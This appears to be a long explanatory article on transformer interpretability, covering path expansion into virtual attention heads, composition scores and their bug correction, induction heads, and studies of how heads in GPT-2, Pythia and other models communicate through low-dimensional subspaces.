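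"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. "Ensemble" has a stronger meaning here than in the unraveled view of Veit and colleagues, where a path has no output of its own. Here each member has its own table of scores, and the scores add up exactly. But the members are still trained together, so the direct path learns whatever the heads leave out, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and it differs from a bigram model trained alone. Ordinary ensembles often average their members' probabilities, whereas adding scores before the softmax multiplies them. If two members each make one word twice as likely as another, averaging keeps the ratio at 2 to 1, while the transformer makes it 4 to 1.

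In the discussion under *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that one-layer attention models are not sets of skip-trigrams, and speculates that assuming they are has misled other researchers. The objection has some merit, because the softmax divides attention among the tokens, so the effect of "keep" depends on everything else in the text, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Several heads can also share one task, in which case no single head's table shows it. The expansion is still exact, but its individual terms may not be the best units for understanding the model's algorithm.

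### Two layers and 169 terms

A second attention layer adds a second bracket:

T = W_U · (1 + Σ A^(h₂) ⊗ W_OV^(h₂)) · (1 + Σ A^(h₁) ⊗ W_OV^(h₁)) · W_E.

With 12 heads in each layer, multiplying out gives (1 + 12)(1 + 12) = 169 terms. One is the direct path, 24 are single heads, and the other 144 are pairs made up of one head from each layer. Each pair has the form

A^(h₂)A^(h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^(h₂) W_OV^(h₁) W_E).

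The term for a path through two attention heads has the same form as a single head's term, but with a product of two attention patterns and a product of two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the pair a virtual attention head. The first head moves information from one token to a second, and the second head moves the result to a third.

For example, two heads might both attend to the previous token in a three-token text, with the first token attending to itself because it has no predecessor. Each head's attention pattern then has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), one for each attending position. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the virtual head's pattern. Its last row is (1, 0, 0), so the third token attends to the first. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads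 may already do this. Composition could also produce more abstract patterns, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

Virtual heads need no weights of their own, and there are many of them. A model with L layers of H heads has C(L, k) × Hᵏ terms that pass through k heads, and (1 + H)ᴸ terms altogether. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models, where they could handle small tasks. An ordinary head has its own attention pattern and 64 or more dimensions, which is more than is needed for a task such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person.

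### Measuring terms by their length

The virtual heads might matter in total even if each one alone has little effect. Testing this by deletion is awkward, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded formula and the model never computes it separately. Elhage and colleagues found a way to do it with a few ordinary runs:

1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the end. Record the loss.
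3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets through paths with one more head.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose the stream starts at 1 and the model has two layers with one head each. The first head returns twice what it reads, and the second returns three times what it reads. The full model gives (1 + 3)(1 + 2) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The first run replaces the heads' outputs with zeros, so both heads read 1 and the stream ends at 1. Their saved outputs are 2 and 3. The second run adds these to the stream, which ends at 6, the sum of the direct path and the two single-head paths. In this run, the second head reads 1 + 2 = 3, so its new output is 9. The third run adds 2 and 9 to the stream, which ends at 12. The increase of 6 between the second and third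 runs is the contribution of the path through both heads.

Elhage and colleagues report that pairs of heads had a "pretty small marginal effect" on the loss in their two-layer model. They conclude that anyone studying such a model should start with the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer.

The procedure does not measure Q- or K-composition, in which an earlier head changes where a later one attends, even though this model uses K-composition. It takes attention patterns from the complete model, so a second-layer head whose pattern depends entirely on a first-layer head still counts as a single head. Virtual heads arise only from V-composition, in which a later head passes on what an earlier one moved. The procedure also measures pairs of heads last, so if they partly duplicate what single heads do, it attributes only the remainder to the pairs.

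Veit and colleagues had also grouped paths by length, but they measured how much of the training signal each length carries. The 2021 procedure measures how much the paths of each length improve the predictions, and it includes all of them instead of a random sample. A model with 96 attention layers would need only 98 runs, however many paths it had. But the procedure gives only one total per length, so it doesn't show which paths of that length matter. Both studies found that short paths account for most of the effect they measured. However, the 2021 result came from a two-layer model, which has no long paths, so its agreement with the result from a 54-block network means little.

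### The same sum, nine months earlier

The work of Dong and colleagues is a better comparison, because it concerns attention and covers deeper networks. They studied networks built only from attention layers and proved that the output is

Σ P_path · X · W_path,

where X is the input with one row per token, P_path is the product of the attention patterns along the path, and W_path is the product of the heads' value and output weights. (There is also a term for biases.) To include skip connections, they add an option 0 to each layer, for a path that bypasses it. They then count C(L, l) × Hˡ paths of length l, the same number as above. They also note that W_path doesn't depend on the input, while P_path does, which is why freezing the patterns is enough to make the sum linear.

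Without skip connections, all tokens quickly end up with the same vector, so the output matrix has rank 1. Suppose the tokens' vectors differ by a small amount r. Each attention score multiplies a query by a key, and adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change the softmax, so the attention weights of different tokens differ only by about r². Every token therefore takes nearly the same weighted average of the vectors, and the differences after one layer are about r² × r = r³. If r starts at 0.5 and the constants in the theorem are set to 1, three layers reduce the differences to 0.125, then about 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth.

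Skip connections can prevent this collapse because one path always bypasses every layer and carries the original differences between tokens to the end. Dong and colleagues prove only that some choices of weights avoid the collapse, and leave a tight bound as an open problem. When they removed the skip connections from BERT and two similar models, the tokens' vectors rapidly became alike, which supports the general picture. They warn that the removal also gives the MLP layers inputs unlike those in training, so the test may understate how much those layers help prevent the collapse.

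Dong and colleagues also tested paths of different lengths directly. They trained three small six-layer networks to memorise random labels, sort letters, and find which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They took a random sample of paths of a given length, added up their outputs, and used only this sum to make predictions. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the path through no heads carried no useful information. They infer that the transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths".

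The inference is too strong, because a path that performs at chance by itself could still improve the total, for example by correcting a frequent error in the others. The term-importance procedure avoids this problem by measuring what paths of each length add to the shorter ones.

Dong and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Veit and colleagues and call its reading of residual networks as collections of paths "analogous" to their own. A chain of citations therefore connects path expansion to the unraveled view, but it is weak evidence that path expansion came from that view. Elhage and colleagues present Dong's paper as the most striking case of earlier work that contains their mathematics, which suggests that they recognised their own result in it rather than starting from it. The citation of Veit also comes from the August 2023 text of Dong's paper, and may have been added after the first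 version of March 2021.

| | Veit and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path is a choice of | Blocks to use or skip | Heads to use or skip | Heads to use or skip |
| Do the terms add up to the output? | Only if the blocks are linear | Yes, for given attention patterns | Yes, for given attention patterns |
| Weights of a term | Not separable | A product of matrices | A table from tokens to scores |
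| Purpose | To explain why deep ResNets train and survive deletions | To explain why deep transformers keep tokens distinct | To find the algorithm in a trained model |

The difference between the last two columns is mathematically small. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each path by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a matrix whose entries relate pairs of words, and then they looked at those entries.

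### Where the expansion stops

MLP layers are the most serious obstacle. Elhage and colleagues show that the expansion still works up to a neuron's input. If W_I holds the input weights of an MLP layer that follows one attention layer, its neurons receive

W_I W_E + Σ A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E),

plus any bias. It also works from the neuron's output onwards, at least in the last MLP layer, where W_U multiplied by the output weights gives each neuron's effect on the scores. But it can't pass through the neuron. The toy model's neuron fires only when the direct path and the head both contribute, so there is no correct way to divide its output between them. MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many heads also interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues expect to understand less than the remaining third this way.

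Normalisation is a milder problem. It divides a whole vector by one number, so the terms remain, but their weights change from text to text. Each layer divides by a different number, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Dong and colleagues had handled normalisation in much the same way, by folding the division into weights that depend on the input.

The frozen attention patterns also need explaining. A second-layer head computes its query and key from a stream with 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs), so its attention score expands into another 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The softmax then turns the scores into weights, which can't be divided exactly among those terms.

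Finally, the expansion of a large model has too many terms to examine one by one. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, so its attention layers alone would give 97⁹⁶ terms, or about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰. Even the terms that pass through only two heads number 42 million. Researchers can use the expansion on a large model only if they can find the few terms that matter.

### Extensions to larger models

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) applies path expansion where it works best, in the first attention layer of GPT-2. Detokenization is the early stage at which a model combines fragments into words. Each vector in the layer's input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so an attention score splits into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The paper uses these terms to explain several aspects of detokenization from the model's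 weights, without running the model on any text.

Expanding paths past the first layer requires handling non-linear functions. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) approximates them with jets, a generalisation of the Taylor series. Suppose the second block computes f(a + b), where a is the original input and b is the first block's output. The method approximates f once around a and once around b, then takes a weighted average of the results. This splits the second block's output into two terms, so a two-block network has four paths: the input, the first block's output and these two terms.

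The approximation can be poor. Let f(x) = x² and a = b = 1, so f(a + b) = 4. Averaging f(a) and f(b) gives 1. Including the slope gives 3, and also including the curvature gives exactly 4. But the slope at a has to be multiplied by b, so the better approximation contains terms that don't belong to a single path. Dherin and Munn met the same difficulty in their formal version of the ensemble.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which they trained to imitate those layers using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. According to the blog summary *Paper of the Day*, they then froze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation for one prompt at a time. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so the researchers can multiply out the weights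 between them, as in path expansion. The resulting attribution graph shows how features lead to other features and finally to the output.

Attribution graphs stop at each feature instead of following every path from input to output, which avoids both the non-linearity and most of the combinatorial explosion. The library *circuit-tracer*, for example, computes only the direct effect of each active feature, input token and "error node" on each other feature and on the scores. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each graph therefore describes only one prompt, and its accuracy depends on how closely the substitute matches the original model.

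Frozen attention remains a weakness. Transcoders read and write at a single position, so influence between features at different positions has to go through attention heads. In a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, researchers acknowledge that the graphs leave out the computations behind attention. They added a method that attributes attention scores, returning to the 2021 expansion of the QK circuit with features in place of heads. Elsewhere in the series, researchers describe trying to build a substitute for the attention layers. It was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions, so they turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem.

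## How can attention heads send information through subspaces?

A path through two heads carries information only if the later head reads some of the directions in which the earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues estimated the overlap between heads from the weights of a two-layer model and used it to work out how the model continues a repeated phrase. They later corrected part of the result because of a bug.

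### Sixty-four dimensions out of 768

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's value matrix W_V has 64 rows of 768 numbers. To compute a value, the head takes the dot product of the stream with each row, which gives 64 numbers. If the stream changes in a direction perpendicular to all 64 rows, none of these numbers changes. These directions form a subspace of at least 704 dimensions, and the head can't move anything stored there.

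The same limit applies when a head writes to the residual stream. Its output matrix W_O has 64 columns of 768 numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of those columns. Attention only averages values from different positions, so it can't add a new direction. The head therefore writes to the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions for any text.

The OV matrix combines the two steps:

W_OV = W_O W_V.

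It has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank, the number of independent directions it can produce, is at most 64. The effective rank is often far lower, according to Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. The QK matrix combines the query and key weights:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

A head computes the score for position i attending to position j as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and divides it by √64 before the softmax. The QK matrix therefore combines two stream vectors into a single number, whereas the OV matrix maps one stream vector to another.

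Models never compute these products, because multiplying by the small matrices one after the other is much faster. Researchers prefer to study the products because the small matrices are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling W_V and halving W_O doubles every value vector but leaves W_OV and the head's output unchanged.

A head has three subspaces for reading (one each for queries, keys and values) and one for writing. Three virtual weights therefore link an earlier head to a later one: W_Q²W_O¹, W_K²W_O¹ and W_V²W_O¹, where the superscripts are layer numbers. Each is a 64 × 64 matrix.

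The 12 heads in one layer of this model could exactly fill the stream without overlapping, since 12 × 64 = 768. But the model has 12 such layers, so heads in different layers have to share directions.

### A message in four dimensions

In a simplified example without normalisation, the stream has four dimensions and each head has one. At some token, the stream starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). One head brings the number 3 from another token and writes it along the second axis, and a neuron writes 5 along the fourth axis. The stream is now (1, 3, 0, 5). A later head with the value weights (0, 1, 0, 0) reads exactly 3. Its virtual weight is 1 with the first head and 0 with the neuron, so the neuron could write 500 instead of 5 without changing what the later head reads.

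Now tilt the writing head by 45 degrees towards the fourth axis, so that it writes along (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). Its message becomes (0, 2.12, 0, 2.12), and the stream holds (1, 2.12, 0, 7.12). What the later head receives depends on its own weights:

| Writer's direction | Reader's weights | Received from the head | Received from the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
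| (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2.12 | 0 |
| (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) | (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) | 3 | 3.54 |
| (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71) | (0, 1.41, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

With its old weights, the reader gets 71 per cent of the message. If it changes its direction to match the writer's, it recovers the whole message but also picks up part of what the neuron wrote. It does best by keeping its direction and using larger weights to amplify what remains, so a tilt needn't weaken the message. But the tilt does disturb any component that reads the fourth axis to get the neuron's 5, since that component now receives 7.12.

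### Three kinds of composition

An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves and so creates virtual attention heads.

Wang derives the Q and K cases from the attention score. Split the stream at each position into the earlier head's message m and everything else, r. Apart from the division by √64, the score is then

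(r_i + m_i)ᵀ W_QK (r_j + m_j) = r_iᵀ W_QK r_j + r_iᵀ W_QK m_j + m_iᵀ W_QK r_j + m_iᵀ W_QK m_j.

The term r_iᵀ W_QK m_j is K-composition, because the message enters at position j, where the head computes the key. The term m_iᵀ W_QK r_j is Q-composition. In the last term, the message enters on both sides. Wang proves that this term's strength, relative to the size of the weights, can't exceed that of either one-sided term, so it doesn't need a separate category.

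### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure each kind of composition by multiplying the two heads' matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors:

- K-composition: ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
- Q-composition: ‖(W_QK²)ᵀ W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
- V-composition: ‖W_OV² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

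For heads of one dimension, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writing and reading directions. Let the earlier head's matrix be o vᵀ, so that it reads along v and writes along o, and let the later head's matrix be b rᵀ, which reads along r. Their product is b (r · o) vᵀ, and its norm is |b| |r · o| |v|. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices, |b| |r| and |o| |v|, leaves

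|r · o| / (|r| |o|) = |cos θ|.

In the four-dimensional example, the score is 1 before the tilt and 0.71 after it. It stays at 0.71 when the reader's weights grow to 1.41 and the full message arrives, because the score depends only on direction, not overall size.

A larger matrix consists of several perpendicular directions, each with its own strength (its singular value). Let a_k be the share of the reader's total squared strength in its direction k, and b_l the writer's share in its direction l. Then, as Wang shows,

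**C² = Σ a_k b_l cos² θ_kl,**

summed over all pairs of directions. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines.

This average also gives the score to expect by chance. If the reader lies along the first axis and the writer is a unit vector in a random direction, the writer's squared coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each has a mean of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The first of these squared coordinates is the squared cosine between reader and writer. Averaging many such squared cosines doesn't change the mean, so randomly oriented subspaces of any size have a mean square score of 1/d. With d = 768, the typical score is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036.

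How widely scores spread around chance depends on the heads. For two single directions, a score of 0.04 is unremarkable. For two 64-dimensional heads whose directions are all equally strong, the same score is about eleven standard deviations above chance by Wang's variance formula, because the score averages many cosines. The directions in real heads differ in strength, which widens the spread, but most pairs in the trained models that Wang measured still score far from chance.

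### What the score can miss

Two heads can use exactly the same subspace and still score below 1. If both use the same 64 directions with equal strength, each direction matches only one of the other head's 64, so C² is 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64 and the score is 0.125. To score 1, both heads must use the same single direction and no others. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed dividing instead by the largest norm the product could have, given the two sets of strengths, so that heads with matching directions in the same order of strength score 1. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* explains their version.

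Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the score gives too much weight to a few strong directions and can change when the two matrices change but their product does not. In the tilted example, if we stretch the second axis of the stream threefold and divide the weights that read it by three, the writer's direction becomes (0, 2.12, 0, 0.71) and the reader's weights become (0, 0.33, 0, 0). The reader still receives 2.12 of the message, but the score rises from 0.71 to 0.95. In a real transformer this change would not be exactly neutral, because stretching the stream changes the number that layer normalisation divides by.

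Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore use the projection kernel, which ignores strengths and adds up the squared cosines between two subspaces. If the subspaces share some axes and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is the number of shared axes. But the projection kernel fully counts even a direction that a head barely reads, which may contribute almost nothing to the head's behaviour.

### How an induction head works

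When a token appears again in a text, an induction head predicts the token that followed it earlier. For example, after "red fox saw red", it predicts "fox". The simplest version of this mechanism needs two heads in different layers.

The first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, and copies that token's identity into a separate subspace. After this layer, the stream holds two pieces of information at each position:

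| Position | Token's own identity | Previous token's identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | (start of text) |
| 2 | fox | red |
| 3 | saw | fox |
| 4 | red | saw |

At position 4, the second-layer head forms its query from the identity of the current token, "red". It forms each position's key from the identity of the token before it, so the only match is at position 2. If the match has a score of 5 and the other positions have scores of 0, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.98. The head therefore attends to "fox" and not to the earlier "red". Its OV matrix reads the identity of the token at position 2 and raises the score of "fox" as the next word.

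This depends on keeping the two identities apart. If the value weights also read the previous token's identity, the head would copy "red" along with "fox".

In symbols, K-composition adds the following term to the score between positions i and j:

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E) t_(j−1),

where t selects a token from the vocabulary. The term compares token i with the token before position j. For an induction head, the matrix in brackets must give high scores to identical tokens, and the second head's OV circuit must copy. A one-layer model can't do this in general, because its key at "fox" depends only on "fox" and its position.

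The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* describes another route, through Q-composition. The first head finds the earlier "red" and copies its position, 1, to the current token. The second head shifts this position by one and searches for position 2. This requires position vectors in the residual stream, where a head can move them. The 2021 models added position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, so they could not use this route unless they reconstructed the positions in some other way.

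### Evidence from the two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on an attention-only model with two layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. They calculated all the composition scores and subtracted the level expected for random matrices of the same shapes. In the diagram they published, only K-composition stood out, and it linked one first-layer head to a few second-layer heads. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

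On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token, as in names like "Dursley" that the model splits into several tokens. When there was no earlier copy, a head attended to a marker at the start of the text and did nothing.

A familiar paragraph is weak evidence because a head could predict the rest of "Dursley" from statistics about which fragments usually go together. The researchers therefore drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The model could not have learned in training which random token follows another. The heads still found the earlier occurrence of the current token and attended to the token after it, so a lookup table of common word pairs cannot explain their behavior.

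Testing the heads on random tokens shows what they do but not how they do it. To test the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues, as they had to identify copying heads. If the account is right, the OV circuit and the matrix that compares tokens through K-composition should both have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures.

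The researchers concluded that this test was not circular, even though they had picked these heads for their high K-composition, since a high score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. The score uses a norm, which squares every entry, so a head that attended away from matching tokens could score just as high as one that attended to them.

### The correction

The diagram of composition scores turned out to be wrong. The matrices involved are large but have low rank, and Elhage and colleagues had written a library to multiply them efficiently. The products AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a program can compute these from whichever product is smaller. The library wrongly used this shortcut for the Frobenius norm, which can differ between AB and BA. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top right corner and B has a single 1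 in its top left corner, with zeros elsewhere, AB is zero but BA has a norm of 1.

Heads of one dimension show what the library computed instead. Let the earlier head read along v and write along o, and let the later head's query and key weights be q and k, all of length 1. The correct K-composition score is |k · o|. With the matrices in the wrong order, the result is

|k · o| × |v · q|.

The extra factor is large only if the later head's query reads the same direction that the earlier head read. An induction head meets this condition because its query reads "red" from the same subspace that the previous-token head copied it from. The faulty score therefore favoured induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

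The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original, mainly because two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one. Elhage and colleagues had already described such heads in other two-layer models, where the heads presumably let an induction head match more than one preceding token.

The link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is still as important. The behaviour on random tokens does not depend on the score, and the bug affected no other diagram. But the claim that this model had no significant composition except with one first-layer head no longer holds, which also weakens the conclusion that most of the other heads act alone, as a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

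The reply about circularity needs a small amendment, because the heads had been selected for something closer to the later test than Elhage and colleagues realised. For one-dimensional heads, the K-composition matrix has the eigenvalue (k · o)(v · q), and the faulty score was its absolute value. The absolute value does not show the sign, so the finding that the eigenvalues were positive was still informative.

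### The same mechanism in other models

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a publicly available two-layer attention-only model. They picked the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads based on behaviour, then examined the weights of these four heads. Measured by the projection kernel, both previous-token heads were strongly linked to the keys of the top induction head, and all other links were weak. The composition score was high for only one of these two pairs and was noisier elsewhere. K-composition therefore also appears in a model that Elhage and colleagues did not analyse, but their composition score can miss a link that the projection kernel finds.

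*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a more elaborate version in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. As in the 2021 account, one group of heads carried information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and other heads later attended to "Sally" and copied it.

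The later heads matched on abstract features, for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, rather than on tokens alone. Suppressing the feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of selected heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunt names instead. This intervention is stronger evidence than weights alone because it shows that the model used the transmitted information.

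A similar text about "Aunt Mary Sue" breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary". Here, two kinds of match contributed separately to the attention scores. Queries for "Mary" matched keys for "token after Mary", much as in the two-layer model, and queries for an aunt's name matched keys for an aunt's name. Pairing a query of one kind with a key of the other contributed little, so the scores depended on at least two separate directions.

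## Do trained language models communicate through subspaces?

The composition score was enough to find the induction circuit in a two-layer model. It is much less useful in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, with MLP layers in between. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads that other researchers had already shown to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues could see the connections only after splitting each head into single directions.

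### Channels one or two directions wide

The test case was indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the attention heads involved. A duplicate-token head marks the name that occurs twice. Inhibition heads read this mark and write a signal at the end of the sentence, which makes a mover head attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" instead. The duplicate-token head affects the inhibition heads' values (V-composition), and the inhibition heads affect the mover head's queries (Q-composition).

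Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W_OV = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

Each term, or component, reads the stream along one direction v, multiplies the result by a strength s, and writes along one direction u. The 64 writing directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the 64 reading directions. Each component then gets its own composition score.

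To see why splitting helps, suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions and share only one, with all the others perpendicular. A message along the shared direction gets through perfectly, but the two whole heads score 1/64, or 0.016, which is below the chance level of 0.036. If we split the earlier head into its components, the shared one scores 0.125 and the other 63 score zero.

In GPT-2 small, one component of a head usually scored well above the others. The top component of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) had a score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components. The duplicate-token head, however, used two components to communicate with the inhibition heads.

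Merullo and colleagues also tested K-composition between a previous-token head, 4.11, and an induction head, 5.5, but their method found no such outlier. This may be because an induction head needs more information than an inhibition head. An inhibition head only has to indicate the first name or the second, which a single number can do. An induction head has to match tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which probably takes many directions. The channel would then exist but use many directions, and two other studies of GPT-2 small support this. Wang scored whole heads and found that 4.11 has the strongest K-composition with every induction head. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a projection kernel, which counts shared directions, and also found a large overlap between what 4.11 writes and the keys of induction heads.

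A high score shows only that a channel is possible, so Merullo and colleagues edited the weights. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single inhibition head usually lowered this measure by 7 to 14 per cent, though it made little difference in head 7.3. When they kept only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head, the measure fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only the strongest component (the one with the largest s). The signal therefore does not travel along the directions that dominate the heads' weights.

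Next, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along one component's writing direction. Moving this vector one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself.

Such interventions can mislead, because they may activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the inhibition signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5 per cent of the average gap between the two names' scores, but reversed the model's choice in only 35 per cent of cases. The channel is evidently a major route to the answer, but probably not the only one.

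Merullo and colleagues used a longer task to test how much information the channel can carry. The model read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. The researchers varied three inhibition components together and recorded which object the mover head attended to at each point of this three-dimensional space. Each object had its own region, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the components to a suitable region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent for three objects and to about 51 per cent for eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the region, so these gains show that the mover head can respond to finer signals than it normally receives, but they don't show that the model could find the answer unaided.

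Pythia-160m also has an inhibition head that relies mainly on one component, so the finding is not limited to GPT-2. It is still surprising that messages line up with singular vectors, because singular vectors are perpendicular to each other and a model's features need not be. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) offer an explanation in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy model with a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The head's QK matrix ended up with one large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the chosen features. They prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly over all directions. The explanation assumes that heads attend because of specific pairs of features, which may be too simple for many real heads.

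### Which channels carry messages?

Weights show which messages a head could receive. To find out which ones it does receive, researchers have to run the model. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, did this for IOI in GPT-2 small, and found that a few singular vectors very often captured the signals between heads. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed the idea into a procedure for single prompts:

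1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where it attends from one to the other.
2. Split the stream at one of these tokens into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Split each output further, along the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix.
4. Remove the resulting pieces, starting with those that seem to affect the attention weight most, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating the procedure on the heads that sent those signals traces a circuit back through the model.

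Franco and colleagues applied this to three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Each signal usually lay along one singular direction. Removing signals often measurably changed performance on indirect object identification (IOI), even though it barely changed the stream's direction (the cosine between old and new was about 0.99). A language model also wrote a short description of each IOI signal. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of the descriptions fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia and 31 per cent in Gemma.

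IOI prompts in four languages used many of the same heads, but the signals often differed by language. One pair of heads can therefore have several channels, which a single score for the pair would hide.

This is the best evidence here that models use narrow subspaces on real prompts, but the procedure is biased toward finding narrow signals. It stops removing pieces once attention is low enough, so it can miss others that duplicate those already removed. It also explains where a head attends but not what the head then moves.

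### Every pair in seven models

These studies began with a known task. Wang instead scored every possible pair of writer and reader, including pairs that involve neurons or the embedding matrices, in three GPT-2 models, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion.

Depending on the model, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the types of composition. Many scored below chance, meaning the later head reads directions unusually close to perpendicular to those the earlier head writes. Wang calls these pairs avoidant.

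| Composition | GPT-2 small: above / below chance | Pythia-6.9B: above / below chance |
|---|---|---|
| K | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Q | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| V | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

Before training, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs lay this far from chance on either side. In the two Pythia models whose training Wang followed, strong coupling appeared within the first 1,000 steps, and avoidance appeared later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

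The avoidant pairs fit the 2021 proposal that heads keep messages apart by using different subspaces. The high scores are harder to interpret. Wang's chance level is based on randomly oriented heads, but trained heads might all tend to use the same few directions, which would raise the scores of many unrelated pairs. Wang therefore applied a stricter test, which compares each pair with other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads passed.

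Similarly, GPT-2 small had 140,927 pairs of neurons with a cosine of at least 0.2 between the direction one neuron writes to and the direction the other reads from, when about 14 would be expected by chance. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tended to be active together, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that the neurons communicate, although two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same thing in the text.

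Wang states that the map shows potential connections, not actual communication. The map also depends on the measure used. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the composition score with their projection kernel on all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small. The two measures correlated strongly overall (0.84 to 0.89), but among pairs in the top 3 per cent of either measure, which are the ones a researcher would want to investigate, the correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.19.

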